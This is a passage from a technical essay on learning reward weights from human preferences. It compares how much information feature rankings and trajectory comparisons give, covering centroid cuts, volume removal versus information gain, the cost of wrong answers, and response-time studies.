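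If two positive differences are equal, the formula divides by zero, and if they are nearly equal, it subtracts large numbers to get a small one. For d = (1.01, 1, −1), the terms are 50.75 and −50. Farber and Kappeler give a longer formula for ties, but a step-by-step method also works and never subtracts. It treats each difference as an amount in favour of A or B, and matches one of A's amounts against one of B's. If A's amount has size p and B's has size m, A's wins with probability p/(p + m). The method removes the loser and keeps the winner, whose remainder has the same distribution as before the match because exponential variables are memoryless. Matches continue until one side has no amounts left. The share kept by choosing A is the probability that B's side runs out first. For d = (1, 1, −1), A wins the first match with probability 1/2, and if it loses, its second amount also wins with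 probability 1/2, so the share is 3/4.

### Importance questions and obvious choices

In an importance question, the trajectories differ in only two features, by equal and opposite amounts, and the formula gives the expected share of one half. With d = (0.3, −0.3, 0), the share is 0.3/0.6 × 0.3/0.3 = 1/2. The zero contributes a factor of one, so features on which the trajectories agree don't affect the share. If the two opposite amounts are unequal, the comparison is a ratio question. Choosing A when d = (1, −2, 0) means that speed matters more than twice as much as lane keeping, and keeps a third of the simplex.

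If A is better on every feature, the terms add up to one, so choosing A removes no reward functions. If the passenger chose B, that would remove all of them, which would mean that either the passenger made a mistake or the program has the sign of some weight wrong.

The same pair would narrow the set of possible weights in a program that allows negative ones. Under a uniform prior on the ball, the first error-free choice always removes exactly half of the possible weight lists, because reversing every sign in a list reverses the choice.

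| Feature difference | Share kept by choosing A | Bits if A | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.3, 0) | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.6, −0.1, −0.5) | 46.8% | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| (1, −2, 0) | 33.3% | 1.58 | 0.92 |
| (2, −1, −3) | 26.7% | 1.91 | 0.84 |
| Better on one of ten features, worse on nine by the same amount | 0.2% | 9.00 | 0.02 |
| Better on every feature | 100% | 0 | 0 |

An error-free choice between two trajectories has only two possible outcomes, so it gives at most one bit on average. In the ten-feature example, choosing A gives nine bits, but only one weight list in 512 leads to that choice. Reducing the space to a thousandth of its size therefore takes about ten comparisons on average, even with perfectly chosen pairs.

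Other kinds of question can provide more information per answer. Choosing the best of four trajectories can give up to two bits on average. Basu and colleagues add questions about features because they consider comparisons far less informative than demonstrations.

### Cuts through the centre

After the first answer, the region is usually no longer a simplex with a convenient set of corners, and the program can't apply the formula directly. It can still find a fairly even split by looking for a pair of trajectories that have equal rewards at the region's centroid. Error-free comparisons always leave a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Grünbaum's inequality, which gave the 36.8% limit for partial rankings, is slightly stronger when the number of dimensions is known. In m dimensions, a flat cut through the centroid leaves at least (m/(m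 + 1))ᵐ of the volume on each side. With n features, the region has n − 1 dimensions, so the smaller side has a share of at least

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

| Features | Smallest possible share | Average bits, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44.4% | 0.991 |
| 5 | 41.0% | 0.976 |
| 10 | 38.7% | 0.963 |
| Any number | 36.8% | 0.949 |

The last row follows because (1 + 1/m)ᵐ is always less than e, as *Centroids and equilibrium points of convex bodies* (2024) explains. The bounds for particular numbers of features are exact. On the simplex, the worst cut through the centre runs parallel to a side and separates the weight lists that give a particular feature at least 1/n of the total weight from the rest. Those lists make up (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ of the simplex, by the formula for minimum weights.

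Before any answers, the centroid is the point where all weights are equal, so a cut passes through it when the feature differences add up to zero. The differences in the first example (0.6, −0.1 and −0.5) add up to zero, and the resulting split of 46.8% to 53.2% is well within the limit for three features.

If every question cuts through the centroid of the remaining region, each answer leaves at most 63.2% of that region. Even in the worst case, 16 answers are enough to reduce the original space to a thousandth of its size, compared with ten if each answer halved it exactly. The program can estimate the centroid by averaging points drawn with hit-and-run sampling.

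The same bound holds for weight vectors scaled to length one. *The Spherical Grünbaum Inequality* (Myroshnychenko, Ryabogin and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a convex region on the sphere fits inside an open half of the sphere, any cut through its centroid leaves at least (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ of the region on each side. The part of the sphere where all weights are non-negative meets this condition.

A car can't produce every combination of features. In dense traffic, there may be no trajectory that is both fast and far from other cars, so the best available cut may miss the centroid. *Approximating a convex body by a polytope using the epsilon-net theorem* (2017) gives a bound for this case. Shrinking the region towards its centroid to a tenth of its width gives a smaller copy. Any cut that touches this copy leaves at least 0.9ᵐ/e of the full region on each side, which is 24% for five features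 and 14% for ten.

### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues introduced volume removal as a way for a robot to choose its questions when answers may be wrong. They use the usual model of human error, in which the probability of choosing A is

1/(1 + e^−gap)

where the gap is A's reward minus B's. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis, describes the method in detail.

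The program starts with a uniform prior on the ball. After each answer, it multiplies the prior density of every weight list by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer. The total is then less than one, and the shortfall is the volume removed. If answers are error-free, each multiplier is zero or one, so the volume removed is the share that the answer rules out.

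Before asking, the program looks for the pair of trajectories that maximizes the smaller of the volumes that the two possible answers would remove. Answer A would remove a volume equal to the predicted probability that the person chooses B, and vice versa, so this is the pair whose two answers are closest to equally likely.

The search chooses both the two trajectories and the scenario they share, which consists of the starting positions and the other car's movements. To calculate the volumes, the program draws weight lists by a random walk that spends more time where the density is high. A simplified multiplier makes the walk easier to start. It leaves the density unchanged where the weights agree with the answer and, where they disagree, reduces it exponentially with the size of the gap.

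The method is greedy, meaning it chooses the best next question without planning later ones. Sadigh proves that it removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible strategy if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. With ε = 0.05, 30 questions chosen this way remove at least 95% of the volume that the best possible strategy removes with ten. The proof relies on diminishing returns, where a question removes less volume on average if other questions come first.

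This guarantee is weak when the aim is to leave very little of the original volume. Suppose the best strategy needs ten questions to leave 0.1% of it, a gain of about ten bits. The theorem then guarantees only that 30 greedily chosen questions leave no more than 5.1%, a gain of about 4.3 bits. Guaranteeing 0.2% would take about 70 questions. The theorem also doesn't account for errors from random sampling or from the search for a good pair, and even the best strategy may remove little volume if the robot can't produce informative trajectories. Sadigh notes that no strict claim of convergence is possible in general.

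The driving experiment used five features: distance from the edges of the road, lane keeping, speed, heading and avoiding a collision with another car. A simulated person with known weights answered the questions. The experiment measured success by the average cosine of the angle between the sampled weights and the true weights, which starts at zero and reaches one when they point in the same direction.

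Sadigh compared volume removal, which constructs a new pair of trajectories for each question, with two alternatives. One picked a random scenario and two weight lists from the current distribution, and showed the best trajectory for each list. The other used volume removal but chose pairs from a fixed sample. The full method came closer to the true weights than either alternative (p < 0.0001 for both), and its estimates had settled close to them after 200 questions. When the program could choose any feature differences, without finding trajectories to produce them, constructing questions was no better than searching a fixed sample. Construction therefore helps because good trajectories are hard to find, not because of the geometry of the cuts.

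Sadigh also tested the method on people, who each answered ten questions. They then rated trajectories based on the learned weights and on altered versions of those weights, and tended to prefer those based on the learned weights. But the method learned very similar weights for most people, so the study did not establish that it can learn individual tastes. Sadigh suspects the features and the simulator were too limited.

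### Why identical trajectories get the best score

Bıyık and colleagues found a flaw in volume removal. If the robot shows the same trajectory twice, a person is equally likely to choose either copy, whatever their reward weights. This even split gives the question the highest possible score, although the answer contains no information about the weights.

The flaw is easy to see in the form of the rule that a program actually computes. The program draws M weight lists and, for each answer, adds up the probabilities of that answer over all M lists. It then squares the two sums and looks for the pair of trajectories with the smallest total:

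(sum of the probabilities of A)² + (sum of the probabilities of B)²

The two sums always add up to M, so the total is smallest when each is M/2. Here are the scores of three questions for four sampled weight lists, where a person with a clear preference follows it 99% of the time:

| Question | Volume removal score (lower is better) | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Identical trajectories | 8.00 | 0 |
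| Two lists clearly favour A, two clearly favour B | 8.00 | 0.92 |
| Three lists clearly favour A, one clearly favours B | 9.92 | 0.74 |

Volume removal gives the useless first question the same score as the excellent second one, and a higher score than the good third one. An answer can be hard to predict because the weights are unknown or because the person can't tell the options apart. The score counts both kinds of uncertainty, but an answer can reduce only the first. With error-free answers, this problem disappears, and the best question is again the one that splits the space most evenly.

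Nearly identical trajectories cause the same problem in practice. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal might ask a person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, a question that splits the range in half but is almost impossible to answer. They argue that the method worked in earlier studies only because its search usually got stuck at a question other than the best one by its own measure.

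### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed information gain instead. It can be written as a difference between two entropies:

information gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer once the weights are known

The first term measures how poorly the program can predict the answer, and the second measures how unsure the person would be of it. A good question has a high first term and a low second one. For identical trajectories, both terms are one bit, so the gain is zero, the lowest possible value. Computing the gain takes about as much computation as volume removal and uses the same sampled weights.

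Choosing questions greedily by information gain has a guarantee of the same form as the one for volume removal, but measured in bits. If the guarantee applies, 30 greedy questions give at least 95% of the bits that the best ten could, which is much stronger than 95% of the volume. However, the proof relies on a classic theorem about sets chosen in advance, whereas the robot picks each question after receiving the previous answers. Sadigh's proof uses a version of the theorem that allows for this.

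The method can also give each question a penalty, measured in the same units as information, and have the robot stop when no remaining question would provide enough information to outweigh its penalty. The penalty can represent the person's time, or it can be lower for pairs of trajectories that differ mainly in one feature, which may be easier to interpret.

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated environments: an abstract linear system with three controls, a car driving near another vehicle, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot whose arm reaches between obstacles. In each, they drew 100 random lists of true weights and let the program choose from 500,000 pairs of trajectories. Information gain learned the weights faster in all four. It also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially early on, and slightly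 fewer than random questions. Adding an "About Equal" option helped volume removal, because pairs of identical trajectories no longer scored best, but information gain still learned faster.

In the user studies, 15 people answered questions about the simulated car and the tossing robot, and 12 about a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in a random order and without knowing which method had produced them. People found the information gain questions easier in all three tasks. With volume removal, they more often reported that they could not tell the options apart, and the difference was statistically significant for the car and the tossing robot.

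The 15 people then compared trajectories based on each method's learned weights, and significantly preferred the one from information gain in both simulations. The study did not run this test on the real robot because finding the best trajectories would have taken too much computation. Participants had ranked the features before the questions began, to make their answers more consistent, so people who have not thought about their priorities may make more mistakes.

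### What wrong answers cost

Suppose a question splits the current probability in half, and the person gives the wrong answer with probability q, whatever their weights. The answer still has an entropy of one bit, but some of that is the person's error. The information gain is

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

| Wrong answers | Bits per balanced question | Questions needed for ten bits |
|---|---|---|
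| 0% | 1.00 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 11 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 14 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 36 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 84 |

An error rate of 10% removes nearly half of the information. Any answer could be wrong, so the program has to keep some probability on both sides of every cut. After one answer with a 10% error rate, the chosen side has 90% of the probability and the other side has 10%. The last column gives the best case, because it assumes that the program can always find another balanced question.

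A fixed error rate is a simplification. In the model that Sadigh, Bıyık and their colleagues use, people make more mistakes when the rewards are close. If everyone answered without error, the two drives in the first example would give 0.997 bits on average. With weights on the simplex and a rationality coefficient of one, the passenger picks B only 54% of the time and the question gives about 0.009 bits, so it would take more than a hundred such answers to get one bit. With a coefficient of ten, the passenger picks B 83% of the time and the question gives about 0.4 bits. The cut is in the same place in all three cases, so its position alone does not determine how much information a real answer gives.

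### Recent work on choosing comparisons

In this model, a larger gap in reward always makes the choice easier. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people are also unsure when two options are entirely dissimilar. Their model of the answers includes this uncertainty, so a program that uses the model has a reason to avoid pairs that are either very similar or entirely dissimilar. Their method constructs new pairs to maximise information gain instead of scoring every pair in a large collection. They tested it on simulated preferences, text summaries and the tuning of a simulated mobile robot.

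Early questions can also be wasted if the program's initial estimates have too little uncertainty. Merker and colleagues consider a person who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee and keeps it well away from a laptop, but pays little attention to its distance from people. A standard program treats the demonstrations as evidence about both features, and then needs questions to correct its mistake. Their method keeps the evidence about the laptop, discards the evidence about people, and assumes that irrelevant objects have weights near zero. Distance to people is then the most uncertain feature, so information gain selects trajectories that differ in that distance.

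The robot also tells the person which features to focus on. If the person follows this advice completely, comparing two trajectories that agree on those features gives no information, however much they differ otherwise. In simulations with few questions, the corrected prior improved on the standard method by up to 30.8%. In a user study, the prior and the advice each improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it more.

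Changing the environment can make more informative trajectories possible. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) describes CRED, which designs the environment for each comparison, much as Sadigh and colleagues chose the scenario. With ten simulated users, its questions were more informative than other methods' during the first ten rounds, and it reached the true reward within 15 rounds. On a task with real street maps, it reduced the error in the reward by 97% compared with the best alternative, but improved the accuracy of the resulting decisions by only one percentage point, since accuracy had started at around 90%.

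Some methods don't require learning all the weights. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), clinicians compare pairs of patient outcomes, and the program selects the pair that should give the most information about a treatment's effect, measured according to the clinicians' preferences. A question that halves the weight space may be a poor choice here if the estimated effect is the same in both halves. Other methods choose questions by regret, the reward lost through a wrong decision. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) also measures information about a specific goal, but selects the question with the best worst-case gain instead of the best average gain.

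Calculating information gain requires a way to sample plausible reward functions, which need not be linear. Sampling is difficult when the reward function is a neural network, which may have a very large number of parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) introduces PreferenceEKF, which makes this sampling practical, so the expected gain can be calculated in much the same way as for a list of weights.

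## How many trajectory comparisons is a ranking worth?

A ranking of seven features gives 12.3 bits, and an error-free choice between two trajectories gives at most one bit on average. Twelve such choices have 4,096 possible outcomes, fewer than the 5,040 possible rankings, so the ranking is worth at least 13 comparisons. If people choose the wrong trajectory 10% of the time, a comparison whose two answers are equally likely beforehand gives 0.53 bits, and the ranking is worth about 23 comparisons.

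| Features ranked | Bits | Comparisons, no errors | 5% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 25 |
| 7 | 12.3 | 13 | 17 | 23 | 44 |
| 10 | 21.8 | 22 | 31 | 41 | 78 |
| 20 | 61.1 | 62 | 86 | 115 | 220 |

The columns with errors assume that the ranking itself is correct, which favours the ranking. The table also assumes perfectly balanced comparisons, but this matters much less. With seven features, a cut through the centre of the remaining region gives at least 0.97 bits on average, so 13 error-free comparisons would usually still be enough.

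If the signs of the weights are unknown beforehand, a person who ranks seven features and says which are good and which are bad gives 19.3 bits of information. That is worth 20 error-free comparisons, or about 36 with a 10% error rate.

A ranking and a set of trajectory comparisons that provide the same number of bits leave regions of equal volume, but those regions can be quite different. A ranking gives the order of all the features without fixing the ratio between any two weights. Thirteen comparisons might pin down the ratio between the weights on speed and distance to other cars but leave open whether heading or lane keeping matters more.

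A demonstration can replace a similar number of comparisons. In the simulations in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, one demonstration followed by ten comparisons did as well as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task, so the demonstration replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. A planner that knew the true weights produced the demonstration, so one from a person struggling to steer a robot arm might replace fewer.

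### Sorting takes questions too

The obvious objection to the table is that a ranking is itself a set of comparisons. Sorting seven features by asking which of two matters more takes at least 13 questions in the worst case, because 12 yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish all 5,040 possible rankings. Ten features take at least 22. A method that Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959 achieves both minimums. A simpler method places each new feature by comparing it with the middle of the sorted list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. It takes at most 14 questions for seven features and 25 for ten.

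A ranking therefore takes at least as many yes-or-no answers as well-chosen trajectory comparisons that provide the same information. It has an advantage only if people can provide each bit with less time or effort, or if they make fewer mistakes.

A ranking may be easier to collect than trajectory comparisons. A question about two features takes a few words, while a trajectory comparison requires the passenger to watch two drives. A passenger who sees all seven features at once can also rank them without going through the pairs one at a time. The program doesn't have to find suitable trajectories either. In the robot study in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, generating each question took about 45 seconds, and several participants complained about the wait. At that speed, 13 questions would take nearly ten minutes to generate.

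A passenger may find it easier to choose between two drives than to say whether heading matters more than lane keeping. To choose, the passenger doesn't need to know what a weight is or how the engineer scaled the features.

### How long people take to answer

In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed people as they gave different kinds of answer to teach a program which words have a positive meaning. People either labelled one word as positive or negative, picked the most positive or most negative word from a list and labelled it, or ranked a list and marked the last positive word. Labelling one word took 4.37 seconds. Ranking took about 4.41 seconds per word, and a four-word list took 17.3 seconds.

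Two other studies timed choices between pairs. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), people compared 8.7 pairs of simulated robot behaviours per minute, spending about seven seconds on each pair. Choices between mobile phone contracts took longer in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025). Thirty students each compared 30 pairs of contracts, described by six criteria such as the monthly fee and the amount of data. They took 28.6 seconds per pair on average, with a median of about 20.

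| Task | Seconds per answer | Maximum bits | Seconds per bit, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1 | 4.4 |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 6.5 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Rank four words and mark the last positive one | 17.3 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| Compare two robot behaviours | 6.9 | 1 | 6.9 |
| Compare two phone contracts | 28.6 | 1 | 28.6 |

If the passenger takes as long per item to rank features as people take to rank words, ranking seven features takes about half a minute. Thirteen trajectory comparisons take about a minute and a half at seven seconds each, or more than four minutes at 20 seconds each. If 10% of the comparisons are wrong, the passenger needs 23 of them, which take between two and a half and eight minutes. By this rough estimate, ranking is between three and 15 times as fast.

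The estimate could easily be wrong. Most people know at once whether "healthy" is more positive than "scary", but they may never have thought about how much a car's heading matters. The time per word may also rise in longer lists. None of these studies timed the same people both ranking reward features and comparing trajectories, which would settle the question.

The word study also shows that fewer answers do not always mean less time. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues simulated annotators from existing ratings of the words. To classify 75% of the test words correctly, the program needed 1,310 labels, 468 picks from four words or 191 rankings of four words. At the measured times per answer, that would take 95 minutes for labels, 51 for picks and 55 for rankings. Compared with labels, ranking therefore needed 85% fewer answers but saved only 42% of the time, and it was slightly slower than picking.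 A program that chose the type of question with the most expected bits per second cut the learning time by more than 57% compared with labels alone.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) held time constant instead. Expert users spent 21 minutes comparing robot behaviours in groups and another 21 comparing them in pairs. The policies trained on group comparisons earned 60.9% more reward on average and were better in seven of ten sessions, but participants rated the pairwise tool as easier to use.

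People do not seem to mind judging importance directly. In *Does technique matter*, a pilot study on valuing health innovations, 74% of respondents preferred comparing criteria in pairs to rating each one on a five-point scale, and 69% preferred ranking them and then allocating points.

### What a comparison adds to a ranking

The table at the start lists rankings and comparisons as alternatives. If the passenger gives both, some of the information overlaps, and the formula for a first comparison can measure how much.

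At corner k of a ranking cell, where the top k features share the weight equally, the reward gap between two trajectories is the average of the first k feature differences, taken in rank order:

(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)/k

The numerator is a running sum. If all the running sums are positive, A has the higher reward at every corner and therefore everywhere in the cell, so the ranking alone determines the choice. Likewise, B has the higher reward throughout the cell if they are all negative.

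When the signs are mixed, the choice still divides the cell. The cell is a stretched copy of the whole simplex, and stretching preserves volume ratios, so the formula for the whole simplex also works for the cell if we replace each feature difference with the running sum at that position divided by the position number.

Take d = (2, −1, −3) for speed, lane keeping and distance, and a passenger who ranks the features in that order. The running sums are 2, 1 and −2, and dividing by position gives 2, 1/2 and −2/3. Two of these are positive, so the formula has two terms:

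2/(2 − 1/2) × 2/(2 + 2/3) = 1

(1/2)/(1/2 − 2) × (1/2)/(1/2 + 2/3) = −1/7

Before the ranking, choosing A kept 4/15 of the simplex and gave 1.91 bits. After the ranking, it keeps 6/7 of the cell and adds only 0.22 bits. Choosing B, now the less likely choice, would give 2.81 bits.

Other rankings change the same question in different ways:

| Ranking | Running sums | Share of the cell that prefers A |
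|---|---|---|
| Speed, lane keeping, distance | 2, 1, −2 | 6/7 |
| Speed, distance, lane keeping | 2, −1, −2 | 3/5 |
| Lane keeping, speed, distance | −1, 1, −2 | 1/7 |
| Lane keeping, distance, speed | −1, −4, −2 | 0 |
| Distance, speed, lane keeping | −3, −1, −2 | 0 |
| Distance, lane keeping, speed | −3, −4, −2 | 0 |

The six shares average 4/15, the share without a ranking. Half of the rankings settle the choice. The comparison gives 0.84 bits without a ranking and an average of 0.36 bits after one, so the ranking already provides more than half of the comparison's information.

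The overlap is the same in the other direction. If the passenger first chooses A, only three rankings remain possible, with probabilities of 54%, 38% and 9%. A full ranking then adds 1.32 bits on average, instead of the usual 2.58.

A result about random walks, which Erik Sparre Andersen proved in the 1950s, shows how often a ranking settles a randomly chosen comparison. Suppose the feature differences are independent draws from one continuous distribution that is symmetric around zero. The probability that all n running sums have the same sign is then

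2 × C(2n, n)/4ⁿ

A ranking settles 62.5% of random trajectory comparisons for three features, 49% for five, 42% for seven and 35% for ten. Some of these would be settled without the ranking because one trajectory is better on every feature, but with seven features they account for less than two percentage points. A program that ignores the ranking and shows random pairs would waste about two questions in five with seven features.

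A program that uses the ranking can avoid the waste. Suppose the passenger has ranked distance first, lane keeping second and speed third. The program could offer a drive that is 0.2 better on distance, 0.2 worse on lane keeping and 0.6 worse on speed. The running sums are 0.2, 0 and −0.6, which become 0.2, 0 and −0.2 after division. By the formula, the weights that favor this drive fill exactly half of the cell, so the answer gives a full bit. They fill only one eighth of the whole simplex, so without the ranking the same question would give 0.54 bits on average.

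Comparisons chosen in this way give information about how much more the top features matter, which a ranking does not specify. In principle, a ranking of seven features followed by ten balanced, error-free comparisons gives 22.3 bits, because the comparisons repeat none of the information in the ranking.

Bıyık and colleagues used nearly this arrangement in their 2019 user studies, where participants ranked the features first, but only to encourage consistent answers. A ranking of the four driving features that Bıyık and Sadigh had used a year earlier would contain 4.6 bits, about as much information as five perfect comparisons or nine with a 10% error rate. Participants answered only 15 comparisons for each method.

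### Asking which feature was responsible

Basu and colleagues combined the two kinds of question by asking people to choose between two drives and then name the feature most responsible for their choice. In their model, people usually name the feature with the largest product of its weight and its difference between the drives, but sometimes name another. The probability of naming a feature is proportional to e raised to a constant multiple of this product.

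With seven features, the passenger's answer gives up to log₂ 7 = 2.8 bits, and the choice between the drives gives up to one more. Naming the feature with the largest weight would also give up to 2.8 bits, but it would rule out different weights. The fast drive A and the slow drive B in the first example differ by 0.6 in speed, 0.1 in lane keeping and 0.5 in distance. If a passenger names distance without error, distance must have at least 1.2 times the weight of speed, but lane keeping could still have up to five times the weight of distance.

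The answer to the follow-up question is also partly predictable. Under a uniform prior, speed has a 52% chance of being most responsible for the gap between these drives, distance 43% and lane keeping 4%. The answer overlaps with the choice, because anyone for whom distance is most responsible must prefer B. For this pair, the choice alone gives 0.997 bits on average, and both answers together give 1.46. The follow-up therefore adds less than half a bit, although a question with three possible answers could give up to 1.58.

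The program can choose pairs for which the follow-up question adds more information. Basu and colleagues prepared 7,000 questions from 40 traffic situations and 19 plausible reward functions, after discarding rewards that encouraged crashes. Each drive was optimal for some reward function. The program then selected questions by volume removal, accounting for both the choice of drive and the named feature.

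In simulations with 20 lists of true weights, the program asked up to 40 questions. The researchers measured the probability the program gave to the true weights and to weights close to them, how well its best guess matched the true weights, and the reward lost when a car followed that guess in new situations. Adding the feature question improved all four measures, whether the answers were error-free or had realistic errors. When simulated users named features more or less reliably than the program assumed, the results ranged from no better than comparisons alone to nearly as good as with perfect answers.

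People may not know which feature was responsible, so the researchers also tested an "I don't know" option. In a test with one set of true weights, the option raised the probability that the program gave to weights near the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8 after 40 questions. But when the program also tried to predict which questions people would skip, the probability fell to 0.23, about as low as with no feature questions. The researchers had expected a better model of the user to help, and suspected that it interacts badly with volume removal.

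The user study had ten participants, all students with at least a year of driving experience. Each answered 20 questions with the feature follow-up and 20 without. The program learned a reward from each set of answers, and the participants compared the resulting drives in ten new situations. They chose the drive learned with the follow-up 74% of the time. They also rated those drives significantly higher on whether the car did what they wanted and whether they would like to ride in it.

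This result does not show that feature questions save time. The study held the number of questions equal, but a question with a follow-up requires two answers. A fair test of efficiency would have given the comparison-only method enough extra questions to take the same amount of time.

In a pilot study with a few users, the researchers estimated each person's weights and then fitted the rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably people choose the trajectory with the higher reward. Unexpectedly, the coefficient was 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 for comparisons with a feature question. If trajectory A's reward is 0.5 higher than trajectory B's, a person chooses A 69% of the time with a coefficient of 1.6 and 94% of the time with a coefficient of 5.65. In a balanced comparison with these error rates, the more reliable answer would give more than six times as much information.

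Basu and colleagues suggest that the questions themselves may explain the difference. Their program selects drives that differ in only a few features so that the feature answer is useful, and such drives may be easier to compare. Thinking about the features may also help. Most users thought it did, and users' average agreement that feature questions improved their comparisons was 6 out of 7.

The coefficient may also have risen because the gaps in reward were smaller. The program selects pairs with small feature differences when it asks about features, and the model multiplies the gap in reward by the coefficient. If the gaps were about 3.5 times smaller, people who made as many mistakes as before would have a coefficient 3.5 times higher, which is the increase the pilot study found. So we can't tell from the fitted coefficients alone how much more often people chose correctly.

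### Later work on answers about features

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) let people describe in their own words what mattered to a choice. The program assumes that any feature a person leaves out is irrelevant to that choice, so it creates new training examples by swapping the values of those features between the two options and keeping the same winner. For instance, if someone prefers one mushroom to another because of its colour and shape, the preference should stay the same when the two mushrooms' weights are swapped.

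Naming the relevant features can be worth several comparisons. If three of six features matter and all 20 possible sets of three are equally likely, naming them gives log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. The program also asked which mushroom was better on each feature separately. Those answers show the direction of each preference but not its strength, so they would add nothing on the weight simplex, where the directions are already known.

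In simulations, the full method needed fewer examples to learn accurate rewards than a method using comparisons alone, especially when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task with eight features, where a language model extracted the relevant features from people's real descriptions.

Peng and colleagues then tested how much effort each type of question takes, using 36 people, 12 for each type. Participants judged mushrooms by scoring rules that the researchers gave them, so they didn't have to work out their own preferences. People who answered questions about every feature took significantly longer and were more frustrated than people who only compared mushrooms. People who also wrote descriptions were neither significantly slower nor more frustrated than the comparison-only group, which is strange because they had the most to do. With only 12 people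 in each group, this may be due to differences between the participants.

A more recent experiment raises doubts about how much reasons add. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of paths for an off-road robot, each tagged with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They trained a neural network on the comparisons with and without the tags, and with and without regularisation, a penalty on rewards that are very large or change abruptly. Regularisation requires no extra answers from people.

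| Training method | Success, lower reward weight | Success, higher reward weight | Judges' preference, higher reward weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| With reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| With regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| With both | 78.3% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

The reward weight in the table controls how strongly the learned reward influences the robot. Three people judged the paths without knowing which method produced them. Comparisons with reasons clearly did better than comparisons alone. But regularisation without reasons did better than reasons without regularisation in all three columns, so part of the benefit of reasons may be that they stabilise training. The path that stayed farthest from obstacles, though, came from using both reasons and regularisation.

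The robot, instead of the person, can also name the features, as in Merker and colleagues' method. Across 20 simulated settings, their corrected prior improved the reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard method. The 12 participants in their user study found questions easier to answer and reported a lower workload when the robot advised them which feature to focus on, but they did not significantly prefer these questions overall.

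When only one feature needed more information, advice to concentrate on it raised the simulated reward quickly, but the reward then declined because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant raised the same problem and was not sure how much priority to give the named feature. A ranking would supply part of the missing information.

Comparisons still required much less physical effort than demonstrations. Merker and colleagues compared their participants with those in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), where the robot also named the feature it was unsure about but then asked people to guide its arm. Average physical demand was 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. The difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

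In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people use language to correct the list of features and demonstrations to show how much each one should count. The corrections can add features that a ranking would miss, since a passenger can only rank the features that the engineer has thought of.

A ranking also assumes that the order of importance stays the same in every situation. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), people taught a robot how their preferences about its distance from a person and from a stove depended on the situation, using up to 100 questions per feature. A passenger might similarly care most about distance to other cars in heavy rain and about speed on an empty motorway. Two unrelated rankings of seven features, one per situation, would contain 24.6 bits, and the passenger would have to sort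 the features twice.

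## Does a small remaining volume mean that the reward is known?

A ranking of five features leaves less than 1% of the possible weight lists, but two passengers who give the same ranking can still want very different drives. One may care almost only about distance to other cars, while the other cares about all five features nearly equally. The volume of the remaining weight lists does not measure how far apart they are or whether they lead to different behaviour.

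### Volume and width

Let the width of a region be the longest straight-line distance between two of its points. The whole simplex has a width of √2, the distance between two corners. In a ranking cell, the two points farthest apart are the corner where the top feature has all the weight and the corner where every feature has the same weight. The distance between them is

√(1 − 1/n)

With five features, the width of the remaining region is 0.89, compared with 1.41 for the whole simplex. The ranking divides the volume by 120 but reduces the width by only 37%.

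Width depends on the two most extreme passengers, so the table also gives a typical distance, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the centre of the region.

| Features | Volume divided by | Fall in width | Fall in typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 42% | 53% |
| 5 | 120 | 37% | 57% |
| 10 | 3.6 million | 33% | 63% |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 31% | 69% |

Volume falls much faster than width because, with n features, it multiplies the reductions in n − 1 directions. Five features give four directions, and shrinking a region to 30% of its length in each divides its volume by about 120. As more features are ranked, the volume of a ranking cell falls towards zero, but its width never falls below half that of the simplex.

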